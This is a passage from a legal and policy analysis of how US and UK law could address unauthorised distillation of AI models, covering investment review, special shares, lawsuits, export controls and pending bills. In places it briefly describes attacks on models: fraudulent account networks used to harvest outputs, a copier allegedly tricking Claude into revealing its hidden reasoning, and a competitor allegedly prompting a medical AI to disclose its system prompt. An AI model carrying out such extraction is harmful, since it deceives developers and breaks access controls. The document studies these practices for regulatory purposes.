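Congress considered widening CFIUS's powers. On 8 November 2017, Cornyn and nine other senators introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), and the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017) contains the full text. One clause covered any arrangement, such as a joint venture, in which an American critical technology company contributed both intellectual property and "associated support" to a foreign person, even if the foreign person invested nothing. The clause made an exception for contributions through "an ordinary customer relationship".

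David Hanke, who worked on the bill for Cornyn, later testified that its drafters were worried about joint ventures, mainly in China, through which a foreign partner could make a "de-facto acquisition" of an American company's industrial capability (Hanke 2021, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). A central concern was know-how about technologies that the Commerce Department no longer controlled, such as older generations of semiconductors.

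"De-facto acquisition of a capability" would be a fair description of successful distillation, but the clause would probably not have covered unauthorised distillation. A contribution is something the company makes, and Anthropic didn't knowingly contribute anything to MiniMax. The clause would also have required the copier to receive support along with the intellectual property. The bill left CFIUS to define both terms, but an API reply, with no engineers to explain how the model works, seems unlikely to have been enough.

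It is less clear how the exception for customers would have applied to a copier using false accounts. Such a copier is hardly an ordinary customer, but each account looks like one to the developer until somebody notices the pattern. The drafters had little reason to think about this, because a customer learns very little about how to manufacture a chip by buying one. The clause would have mattered more where a developer agreed to help a foreign company.

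The 2017 bill also helps interpret the rule against evasion. A clause on evasion came immediately after the clause on contributions, with nearly the same wording as the one now in the U.S. Code (2018). If the evasion clause had covered transfers of technology without any investment, the senators would have had less need for the clause on contributions. This isn't conclusive, since the clause on contributions would also have covered companies that weren't trying to evade anything. But Congress removed that clause and kept the one on evasion, so it would be strange to use the evasion rule to restore the power Congress rejected.

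Opinions differ about why Congress removed the clause. Hanke blames American companies with large operations in China, which shared technology through joint ventures there and opposed the clause "aggressively". Hanke says they were more comfortable with export controls because the Commerce Department, which administers them, had been much less concerned about technology going to China.

Hanke was on the losing side of this dispute, and the companies had better arguments than that account suggests. BSA (2018), which represents the software industry, argued that export controls would offer "greater certainty and efficiency". This is plausible, because a company can check whether a listed technology needs a licence, but it can't know in advance how a committee will judge a deal. The clause would also have extended CFIUS's work from investment coming into the country to technology going out,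 as the American Action Forum's *The Current Status of Reforms to the Foreign Investment Review Process* explains. In May 2018, the Senate committee removed the language on joint ventures, and the House committee's version didn't contain it either.

Congress instead required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export. Under the section Congress enacted, the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the Commerce Department may require a licence, but doesn't have to, when an American company sells or licenses a finished item that it generally makes available to customers, distributors or resellers.

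### Whether an API customer controls an asset under British law

The United Kingdom's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* has a much wider trigger. Ministers can call in a "trigger event" for review, which occurs when a person gains control of a company or a "qualifying asset". Qualifying assets include "ideas, information or techniques" of economic value, and the Act gives trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software as examples. Under the Act, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring some right or interest connected with it, if that right lets the person use the asset or decide how others use it, or do either more than before.

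An ordinary API customer comes close to meeting this definition. A model is software, or something very like it. It doesn't have to be British, provided its owner uses it to supply services to people in the United Kingdom, as the large American developers do. The customer acquires a contractual right relating to the model and can then "use" it in the everyday sense. If this reading is correct, every new business account and every upgrade to a larger plan is a trigger event.

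We can't reject the broad interpretation merely because it covers too many accounts, since the Act is equally wide elsewhere. The Act covers tangible moveable property, so a company in London that buys a laptop gains control of a qualifying asset. It exempts most purchases that individuals make outside their trade, business or craft, which suggests Parliament expected that everyday purchases would otherwise count. It leaves ministers to pick out the few purchases that threaten national security.

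A better objection is that an API customer buys a service. The developer runs the model and sends back the result, and the customer no more gains control of the model than someone sending a parcel gains control of the courier's van. The Act's definition of use also includes altering, disposing of and destroying an asset, and a customer can't do these things to weights on somebody else's computers. The Act's wording doesn't settle the matter, but for an ordinary account, treating access as a service seems the more natural interpretation. It is less convincing for a customer who can fine-tune a version of the model through the API, because that customer does alter something.

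Even under the broad interpretation, the trigger event would be opening the account. The customer gains no new right over the teacher model when it later trains a student model on the replies it has saved. Ministers would have to recognise the danger from an account that might look like any other.

Another possibility is that the outputs are themselves qualifying assets, since they are information with economic value. A company that buys a database of transcripts acquires a right to the database and can then use it. The developer doesn't have to take part in the sale, because a trigger event depends on what the acquirer gains. So the Act might cover purchases like those Anthropic attributes to SenseTime, which fall entirely outside the illustrative clause.

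Two things would limit its value in practice. The database would need a connection with activities or customers in the United Kingdom, and a database that foreign vendors compiled from foreign users might not have one. The buyer also wouldn't have to report the purchase, because the Act requires notification only for acquisitions of companies and similar entities. Ministers can extend that requirement to specified assets by regulation, but until they do, they would have to find out about the sale themselves.

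The Act also requires the acquirer's ability to use the asset to result from a right, so it fits copying less well the more clearly unauthorised the copying is. A thief who takes a model's weights can use them but has acquired no right to them. A company with a fraudulent account may have some right to send requests until the developer cancels the contract, but it has no right to train on the replies. If the developer had licensed the company to train on them, the company would have acquired roughly the kind of right the Act requires.

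## Distillation that the developer permits, and models derived from its own

A special share binds the company, so it works much better against copying that the developer has agreed to than against unauthorized copying. Licensing a partner to train on a model's outputs and publishing the model's weights are both company decisions, and a charter can require the government's consent for almost any decision, whether or not it transfers weights. U.S. Steel, for example, needs consent to cut salaries, which transfers no assets.

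Distillation is permitted when the developer licenses, assists or knowingly tolerates it. Laws against copying are unlikely to stop permitted distillation. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill against unauthorised distillation, exempts training that the model's owner has authorised.

### A partner that may train on the outputs

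Apple's agreement with Google is the best documented example. In a joint statement on 12 January, Google (2026) and Apple announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini models. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the agreement allowed distillation, meaning that Apple could have Gemini perform tasks and explain its reasoning, and use the results to train smaller models. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* remarked that Apple was paying for what Chinese companies were allegedly doing in secret.

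In June, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice-president for AI, confirmed that Apple had trained four of its five new models with its own data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Apple's technical description of the models mentions its collaboration with Google and lists "synthetic data" among the training data, but doesn't mention distillation, so someone who read only that description could easily miss that these are derived models.

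It is hard to tell how much Apple's new models gained from Gemini. Apple's graders preferred the new main server model on 64.7% of prompts and the 2025 version on 8.7%, but Apple had also changed the model's design and done much more pre-training.

If a government had held a special share in Google with the terms of the illustrative clause, its veto might have depended on where Gemini was running. The Decoder reports that Apple has full access to Gemini "within its own data centers", which could mean Apple's or Google's. If they are Apple's, Google presumably supplied a copy of the weights, which would have required the government's consent. If they are Google's, it supplied no copy, and the clause's provision on licences probably wouldn't apply either, because Google also licenses Gemini to others and a multi-year agreement presumably ends. The government could then have had no say over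 a deal that gave Apple both Gemini's reasoning and the right to train on it.

Google's special share also wouldn't bind Apple. Apple stores one of these models, which has 20 billion parameters, in the flash memory of customers' devices, so weights trained partly on Gemini's outputs leave Apple's premises whenever it sells a suitable device. A government that objected to this would have to require Google, as a condition of consenting to the original deal, to restrict Apple by contract.

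*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft also fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on reasoning traces and answers from OpenAI's o3-mini, using more than 1.4 million prompts. The student, and a version with some further reinforcement learning, gained over 50 percentage points on competition maths. They also gained 30 to 60 points on planning and algorithmic problems that the training had not targeted, which is strong evidence that a student can improve on tasks outside the sample.

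Microsoft had a broad licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which presumably allowed this. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* says the licence to its models and products will run through 2032 but will no longer be exclusive. The illustrative clause covers only exclusive or unlimited licences, so it could stop covering this one, even though Microsoft might learn as much from the outputs as before.

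### Better access for one customer

A developer can also help a favoured buyer without changing the contract. Suppose a customer pays for final answers, up to a million requests a month. Someone at the developer could raise the limit to 20 million and switch on full reasoning traces at the same price per token.

The traces may matter much more than the higher limit, since the student model in *The Distillation Game* learned little school-level maths from final answers alone. But the illustrative clause covers neither change, because the customer receives no weights and its licence is still neither exclusive nor unlimited.

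The government could ask for a clause forbidding the company to "assist or knowingly allow" distillation. This would be hard to enforce because developers have ordinary reasons to treat customers differently. Large customers need higher limits, and an engineer debugging a program may need to see the model's reasoning. A simpler rule would require the government's consent before any customer receives full reasoning traces. The government could check compliance without knowing anyone's purpose, but it would have to consider many harmless requests.

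### A developer that sells its own student

A veto over the sale of a named model would not cover a student model trained on its outputs. The developer could sell the student's weights and keep the original. DeepSeek, for example, could have sold its 32-billion-parameter student of R1, transferring much of R1's ability in maths without selling R1's own weights.

The illustrative clause avoids this by defining "Model" as any AI model that the company has trained, including a student. The disadvantage is that it also covers every minor model, and a government would hardly want to approve every sale of those. For example, *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French developer Mistral used distillation to fix a reasoning model with only 3 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was wordy and repetitive, and sometimes never stopped writing. Mistral trained it to match the probabilities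 of another Mistral model, Magistral Small 1.2, which made it less wordy and its later training more stable.

The definition is also too narrow, because it leaves out student models that somebody else trained. Apple's models are derived from Gemini, but Google didn't train them.

### Publishing the weights

A developer can give away a model's capability by publishing its weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-oss-20b. A clause that only restricts selling the weights wouldn't apply, because the developer isn't selling anything.

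The illustrative clause probably would, because it also covers supplying a copy to another person. If the developer lets everyone use the weights for any purpose, the part on unlimited licences should apply as well. A developer might still argue that it supplied nothing and only left a file where others could copy it. To prevent this, the clause should say "make available".

The veto has to come before the weights are published. A court could declare the publication void, but this wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded. Those people can also distil the model from its full probabilities. A developer could instead publish a million of the model's reasoning traces. That might help rivals a great deal, and the illustrative clause wouldn't cover it because the traces contain no weights.

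### How to define a derived model

A clause that covers student models trained by other companies must define which models count as derived. The definition could depend on how a model was trained, how well it performs, or how much of its training data came from the teacher.

| Test | A model is derived if | What the test misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Someone trained it on the teacher's outputs | Training that the owner conceals | Simple chatbots; models trained on web pages that happen to contain the teacher's answers |
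| Performance | It scores close to the teacher on agreed benchmarks | Students that match the teacher in only one field | Rival models that reached the same level independently |
| Share of data | The teacher's outputs exceed a set share of its training data | Small, well-chosen datasets | Minor tools trained almost entirely on the teacher's answers |

DeepSeek's results show how arbitrary a performance test can be. If a model counted as derived when it scored within 5 points of the teacher, R1's 32-billion-parameter student would be derived on MATH-500 but not on the other three benchmarks, where it trailed by 7 to 9 points. With a 6-point margin, the model DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone would also count as derived on MATH-500, although it never trained on R1's answers.

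The result of a test based on the share of data depends on the denominator. DeepSeek's first 150,000 alleged exchanges with Claude would amount to about 0.002% of V3's pre-training data, so they would fall below even a 1% threshold. The share of fine-tuning data is more informative. In Microsoft's case, o3-mini wrote all the answers used for fine-tuning. But a company might also train a spam filter entirely on a few thousand of Claude's judgments, and that would not transfer frontier capability.

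The method test seems the best starting point for permitted distillation, because the companies know what they trained on and have less reason to hide it. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, Microsoft introduced a later model, MAI-Thinking-1, as its first reasoning model not distilled or fine-tuned from another developer's model. A company that can say this about one model can presumably say whether it is true of its others.

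### The definition New York adopted and then removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, imposed safety duties on large developers of frontier models, which it defined by both method and performance. As passed, the act covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing power. It also covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million.

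The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Each condition reduces false positives but also leaves something out:

- "Supervised" probably excludes reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's answers.
- "Smaller" excludes a rival's student that is as large as the teacher. Outsiders often don't know how large a closed model is.
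- "Similar or equivalent" gives no benchmark or margin, so it has the problems of any performance test.
- The $5 million threshold counts only the final training run. If that means the fine-tuning, very few students would reach it. At $3 per chip-hour, the run in *s1* would have cost about $21.
- The teacher had to qualify through its own training, so the student of a student didn't count.

The act would have done little about a rival that distilled another developer's model. Its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and a company whose only such model was a $6 million student was well below that. But a developer that had already spent that much on the teacher would have had to follow the rules for its own student too.

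Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that removes almost all of this and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended law drops the distillation provision and closely follows California's definition of a frontier model. The wish to match California seems enough to explain the change, so we shouldn't infer that lawmakers found the definition of distillation unworkable.

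The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition mentions only work on the model itself, not the computing power used to train its teacher. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. A student built on V3 would probably stay far below the threshold, however much it learned from a larger teacher. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or license other developers' models, including through an API, are not frontier developers, so using a frontier model doesn't bring them within the law either.

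The most useful wording that remains is the definition of "deploy". In the original act, this included making a model "foreseeably available" to third parties for use, modification or copying. The amended version drops "foreseeably" and no longer counts the developer's own use, but it still requires no buyer or payment, so publishing the weights should count. It makes an exception for giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the frontier model itself, which probably wouldn't cover a partner that uses the teacher to train a different model. Under the amended act, a developer that deploys a frontier model has to publish information about it. A large developer must also have filed a disclosure statement with the regulator and paid a fee, according to Cooley. A special share could use the same definition but require consent to deploy, instead of disclosure and a fee.

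### A broader clause

The following addition to the illustrative clause uses the method test and avoids New York's conditions on size and cost.

> **Illustrative addition (constructed for this text)**
>
> The Company shall not, without the same consent:
>
> (5) authorise, assist or knowingly allow another person to train a Derived Model; or
>
> (6) make public the weights of a Model, or a collection of its outputs intended for training.
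>
> "Derived Model" means an AI model of any size that a person trains on a Model's outputs, including any scores or tasks that the Model writes.

The government would have to consent to a deal like Google's with Apple, and also to a bakery training a small chatbot on Gemini's answers. It could cover cases like the bakery's by consenting in advance to all student models that score below a certain level on agreed benchmarks. The performance test would then apply only to models trained on the developer's outputs, so it couldn't affect a rival that had reached the same level independently. Nobody knows a student's score before training, so the developer's contract would have to require a test before the partner used or released the model.

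### Deliberate tolerance or weak security

"Knowingly allow" would be the hardest part of the clause to enforce, because copying that a developer tolerates can look the same in its logs as copying done covertly. A huge number of coordinated requests may show that a customer is distilling the model, but not that the developer knew.

Whether the developer treated this customer differently can help distinguish permission from weak security. Moonshot allegedly got Claude to turn a coded reference back into its hidden reasoning. Other customers could presumably have tried the same trick, so it suggests weak security. But if only one customer's account displays full reasoning traces, somebody probably changed a setting, and the developer should have a record of who did it and when.

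The government should also look at what the developer did after it found out about the copying. Suppose its security staff report on 1 March that an account is collecting training data. If the developer closes the account within a week, it probably didn't tolerate the copying. If the account is still open in June, and the sales department has raised the account's usage limit, the developer has in effect given permission. Delay alone is weaker evidence of permission, since investigators may leave an account open for a while to trace others connected to it. Continued copying is also weak evidence, because copiers can return under new names.

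A developer also needs a reason to tolerate copying, and revenue from selling the outputs is rarely a good reason. On the assumptions used earlier, Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges would have cost about $4.5 million, a small sum for a large developer that risks strengthening a competitor. A large investment or cloud contract from the same buyer would be more suspicious. Anthropic's public accusations are evidence that it did not tolerate copying.

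A charter could avoid the question of what the developer knew by setting a deadline. For example, the developer might be in breach if it left an account open for more than 14 days after its own staff had identified distillation. A breach would be much easier to prove, but the developer would also have a reason not to look for copying.

A duty to report incidents would help create a dated record. The original RAISE Act required large developers to report unauthorised use of a frontier model within 72 hours of learning about it, if the incident showed an increased risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Some distillation campaigns might have met that condition. The amended act no longer lists unauthorised use. It lists unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if this results in death or injury, and distillation doesn't involve access to the weights.

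## Legal claims, sanctions and export controls against the copier

A special share in the developer doesn't bind a copier, but the developer can sue the copier for breach of contract, copyright infringement, misuse of trade secrets or unauthorised access to computers. A government can also freeze the copier's assets or cut off its supply of American chips. It doesn't need a special share to do so, because these powers don't depend on who owns the developer.

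Most of these legal claims, sanctions and export controls are untested against distillation. American developers have responded to distillation campaigns mainly by closing accounts and publishing accusations. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a March 2026 article in favour of sanctions, found that the copiers faced "no meaningful legal or commercial consequences". The closest court decisions concern scraping, the use of a program to collect large amounts of data from a website.

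### Breach of contract

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. A customer that does so has broken a contract, even if the outputs are neither secret nor protected by copyright. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal court in California ruled in November 2022 that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and paying people who used fake accounts to view them. The case ended with an agreed judgment of $500,000.

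A developer would first have to show that the copier accepted its terms. If a proxy service opened the accounts, the developer needs evidence connecting the service to the copier, such as the metadata Anthropic describes. A company that bought transcripts or found them on the web may never have accepted any terms. In January 2024, another California court held that Meta's terms didn't prohibit the data company Bright Data from collecting public pages without logging in.

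The copier might also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract. States make contract law, and some courts won't let a company use it to create what amounts to a private copyright. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge relied partly on this reasoning to reject claims based on X's terms, because X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. A developer could cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) in response. ProCD sold a database compiled from more than 3,000 telephone directories. The court assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings but still enforced a licence that forbade commercial use, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Courts in different parts of the United States still disagree.

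A developer that won its claim might still not recover much. If the copier paid for the outputs, the developer has already received the price, which earlier estimates put at about $4,500 for DeepSeek's first 150,000 alleged exchanges. Losing business to a better rival is the more serious loss, but the developer would need the rival's training records to prove that loss.

Collecting the money would be even harder. The United States has no treaty with China on enforcing each other's judgments. A Chinese court first enforced an American money judgment on the basis of reciprocity in 2017, and such cases remain rare. Arbitration might work better, because China belongs to the New York Convention, which requires its members to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. But a developer could rely on an arbitration clause only if it could show that the copier, and not just a reseller, had agreed to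 it.

### Copyright

Copyright is a weak claim because American law requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture whose owner named a machine as its only author. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing prompts doesn't normally give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. An ordinary answer from Claude therefore probably has no copyright for a distiller to infringe.

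If a user did contribute enough to an output to be its author, the user would own the copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in outputs to their customers, so they would be suing over rights they no longer held. They have a much stronger claim to copyright in their software, but a distiller doesn't copy the software.

The result can be different when people wrote the copied text, as in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters refused to license its material to Ross, a competitor that wanted to build a legal search tool. Ross then bought about 25,000 sets of legal questions and answers that a contractor had prepared using Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions. This was much like distillation through a vendor, except that human editors had written the summaries. In February 2025, a judge found that Ross had infringed the copyright in more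 than 2,000 of the summaries and rejected its fair use defence. Ross appealed.

### Trade secrets

American trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids acquiring this information by "improper means", which include theft and misrepresentation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition" from improper means, so a company may buy a rival's product and study how it works. A distiller could argue that it did this with a chatbot, but the developer would answer that buying a product under a false name is misrepresentation.

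*Compulife v. Newman* is the most helpful decision for developers. Compulife kept a database of life insurance prices and let the public look up individual quotes on a website. Its competitors hired a hacker, who used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. In 2020, an appeals court held that collecting them this way could be misappropriation even though every quote was public, because a program can take far more than any person could. The competitors lost the second trial, and in 2024 the appeals court upheld the finding that they had misappropriated a trade secret.

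Sixteen million exchanges with Claude resemble Compulife's prices in that no single reply is secret but the whole collection might be. However, Compulife's prices were already in a database, and the hacker took a large part of it. Claude writes its replies when someone asks for them, so a distiller isn't taking pieces of an existing collection. The developer would also have to identify the secret. It might point to Claude's ability to solve certain problems, but a court could regard that as something any customer can observe. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

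The developer has a stronger claim over the hidden reasoning that Moonshot allegedly tricked Claude into revealing, because it can point to particular text that existed before the trick and that it had tried to keep secret.

*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts in February 2025, raises a similar question. OpenEvidence makes an AI tool that answers doctors' medical questions. It accused Pathway, a Canadian competitor, of using another person's professional identification number to get access and writing prompts to make the tool reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. A system prompt is also a specific text that exists before anyone asks for it. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on whether such prompting is an improper means.

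Trade secret law can reach further abroad than most private claims. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court allowed Motorola to recover profits that Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had earned worldwide with stolen code, because Hytera had promoted its radios at American trade shows. A Chinese AI developer that built a model with another developer's secrets and marketed it in the United States might face the same argument. But Hytera's employees had taken source code, so Motorola could easily identify the secret.

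### Unauthorised access to a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. Liability depends on how the copier got in, so the developer wouldn't have to prove that anyone trained a model on the outputs.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to search. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because liability depends on whether someone may enter that part of the computer, not on their reason for doing so. A customer who opens an account honestly and trains a model on the replies is in much the same position, so breaking the rule against training is probably not enough to violate the Act.

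A banned copier that comes back under another name is in a worse legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, and switched IP addresses to get round a block. An appeals court held that the company accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation after it received the letter. The court also counted the time Facebook's employees spent investigating towards the $5,000 loss threshold. The case against a copier would be stronger still if it used stolen credentials, as Anthropic says some proxy services did.

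The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thinks campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to defeat access controls likely violate this law. Just Security agrees that the law may fit better than trade secret law, but points out that prosecutors would struggle to enforce indictments against people in China. The law also wouldn't apply to a company that only bought transcripts from someone else.

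### Whether developers are complaining about their own conduct

The developers that object to distillation trained their own models on other people's work. After Anthropic's accusations in February 2026, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security accepts that American developers often collected training data in ways that may have broken websites' terms of service.

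It replies that the copiers used tens of thousands of false accounts to get round restrictions, that authors can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping the copied abilities from China's military. The last reply may justify action by the government, but it doesn't answer the charge of hypocrisy, since it would apply even if the developers had behaved worse than the copiers. The point about lawsuits is stronger, because an author can sue Anthropic in San Francisco and expect to collect, whereas Anthropic could hardly expect the same from a suit against DeepSeek.

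One of those authors' suits, *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), suggests how a court might treat a distiller. The judge held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. A distiller could cite the ruling on training to argue that learning from text is lawful. Anthropic could reply that how a company gets the text is a separate question, as it was in *Bartz*, and that using false accounts is more like piracy than like buying a book.

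### Why export controls miss text

A developer that brings a private claim must itself find the copier, prove the loss and collect the money. Governments have more powerful tools, but they designed most of them for goods.

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. In January 2025, the Commerce Department created an export classification for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Four months later, it announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary of new rules, reports that the department removed the classification in November 2026. Even if enforced, the rule would not have covered distillation, because API customers never receive the weights.

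Controls on chips don't cover distillation because the teacher runs on the developer's own chips and only text crosses the border. Some text could count as controlled technology, such as detailed instructions for making a controlled item, and a program that Claude writes might count as software. But a copier wants text like solutions to maths problems, which wouldn't normally need a licence. Export rules also place the duty to comply mainly on the sender, and a developer deceived about a customer's identity doesn't know to apply for a licence.

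### NSTM-4 and the House bill

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to share information about the campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, work with them on best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable. The memorandum itself doesn't penalise anyone. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

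The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, or H.R. 8283, would go further. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April, it defines a model extraction attack as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The copier must also do at least one of the following:

- get round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
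- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to train or improve another model.

This definition avoids most of the difficulties with private claims. Breaking the developer's terms would be enough to meet it, so the government wouldn't have to identify a trade secret, find an owner for the text or calculate a loss.

The government would still have to show why the copier wanted the outputs. The bill lets it infer this from the number, pattern and timing of the requests, their concentration on particular abilities, coordinated use of several accounts, and a correlation with the development of another model. The timing of MiniMax's alleged traffic would support such an inference. But timing alone would be poor evidence against a company that releases models often. No day in 2025 was more than about six weeks from a DeepSeek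 release, so almost any traffic from DeepSeek that year would seem to match its release schedule.

The bill exempts training that the owner authorises or that complies with the owner's terms, so it wouldn't affect a deal like Google's with Apple. It also applies only to closed models owned by Americans, so it wouldn't cover training on GPT-oss-20b, one of the models on the agencies' list.

The House bill's wording leaves two other gaps. It refers to "querying" the model, but SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts without sending the queries itself. The wording also misses a company that only forwards its users' requests to Claude and saves nothing, because that company isn't training or improving another model. The bill has a separate category for foreign businesses that knowingly provide accounts to get round location restrictions, which would include many resellers. It makes an exception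 for services that hide a user's location to help people in China and similar countries use the internet for free expression.

### The BLADE Act and the status of both bills

On 5 August 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Its definition is nearly the same but uses "extraction" instead of "querying", which might make it easier to cover bought transcripts. The main difference is that its penalties are mandatory. The table compares the two bills as introduced.

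| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the copiers | State Department, within 180 days | Commerce Department, within 180 days |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on companies caught after the first assessment | Commerce must add every company that it identifies, including for earlier attacks |
| Freezing assets in the United States | The president may | The president must |
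| Waiver | Not needed, since the penalties are optional | The president may waive either penalty after giving Congress reasons |
| Public list of attackers | Yes | Yes |

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. Under the House bill's original wording, the committee would vote only on attacks the government identified after its first assessment. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 might therefore lead to frozen assets but not to a vote on the Entity List, unless the companies kept copying. This would give the companies a chance to stop, which suits a bill meant to change behaviour. The BLADE Act would penalise past copying as well. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, says the bill would "authorize" export controls and sanctions,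 but the bill's text says the government "shall" impose them.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. On 22 April, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives voted 43 to 0 for an amended version of H.R. 8283. Just Security mentioned that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill, but in mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. The U.S. Senate's record of the BLADE Act ends with its referral to the banking committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again.

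Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that other members of both parties proposed a milder bill in October, under which NIST, the government's standards institute, would write guidance on distillation attacks.

### Objections to the two bills

Critics object that the bills let private companies decide what deserves a government penalty. A developer writes its own terms and can change them at any time. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language article on H.R. 8283, reports a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

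The objection is sound. Suppose that a university group in Toronto opens an account in its own name, sends 59,000 questions to a closed American model and trains a small model on the replies, much as Muennighoff and colleagues did with Gemini. If the developer's terms forbid this, the group has carried out a model extraction attack. Both bills count any foreigner who does so, wherever they live, as a "person" or "entity" of concern. Under the BLADE Act, the Commerce Department would have to put the group on the same list as suppliers to foreign armies, unless the president intervened.

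Supporters could reply that the government would never pursue such a case. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to affect "very few additional people and entities". That is somewhat reassuring for the House bill, which leaves the penalties to officials' judgment, but less so for the BLADE Act. The proposed change would also lose little coverage. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer normally has to hide its identity to get an account, and a rule that required fraud would still cover that developer.

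Another criticism, relayed by 何, is that the public list of attackers would rely too much on what AI companies disclose. 何 also passes on the suggestion that the government publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Just Security replies that the bill would improve on the present situation, in which most of the evidence comes from the developers. The government would have to assess each company's methods and report to Congress. However, both bills forbid the government to publish a developer's confidential information without permission, so a developer could withhold the details that an accused company would need to defend itself. The impossible dates in the agencies' September advisory are a good reason to publish at least the models, dates and numbers of requests.

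People who want sanctions disagree about whether they should be mandatory. Just Security prefers the House bill's approach because a president who can delay or withdraw a penalty can use it to bargain, for example by offering not to sanction a company if it closes its fraudulent accounts. Supporters of mandatory penalties argue that presidents often don't use optional ones, especially during trade talks. The BLADE Act's waiver is a compromise, since the president could still bargain but would have to explain each exception to Congress.

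Sanctions would also hurt some American companies. Cloud providers would have to check their customers more carefully, and companies that have built products on Chinese open models might not know whether they could keep using the models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which worked with the committee on China to investigate the use of Chinese models, says there are many such companies. Just Security accepts these concerns and suggests licences and transition periods. It also warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

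Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but wants changes to protect legitimate research. Rewording the bill could do that, but it couldn't solve another problem that Just Security mentions. Once a copier publishes a model's weights or methods, other Chinese developers can learn from them, and sanctions on the original copier don't reach those developers.

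### What the government has used so far

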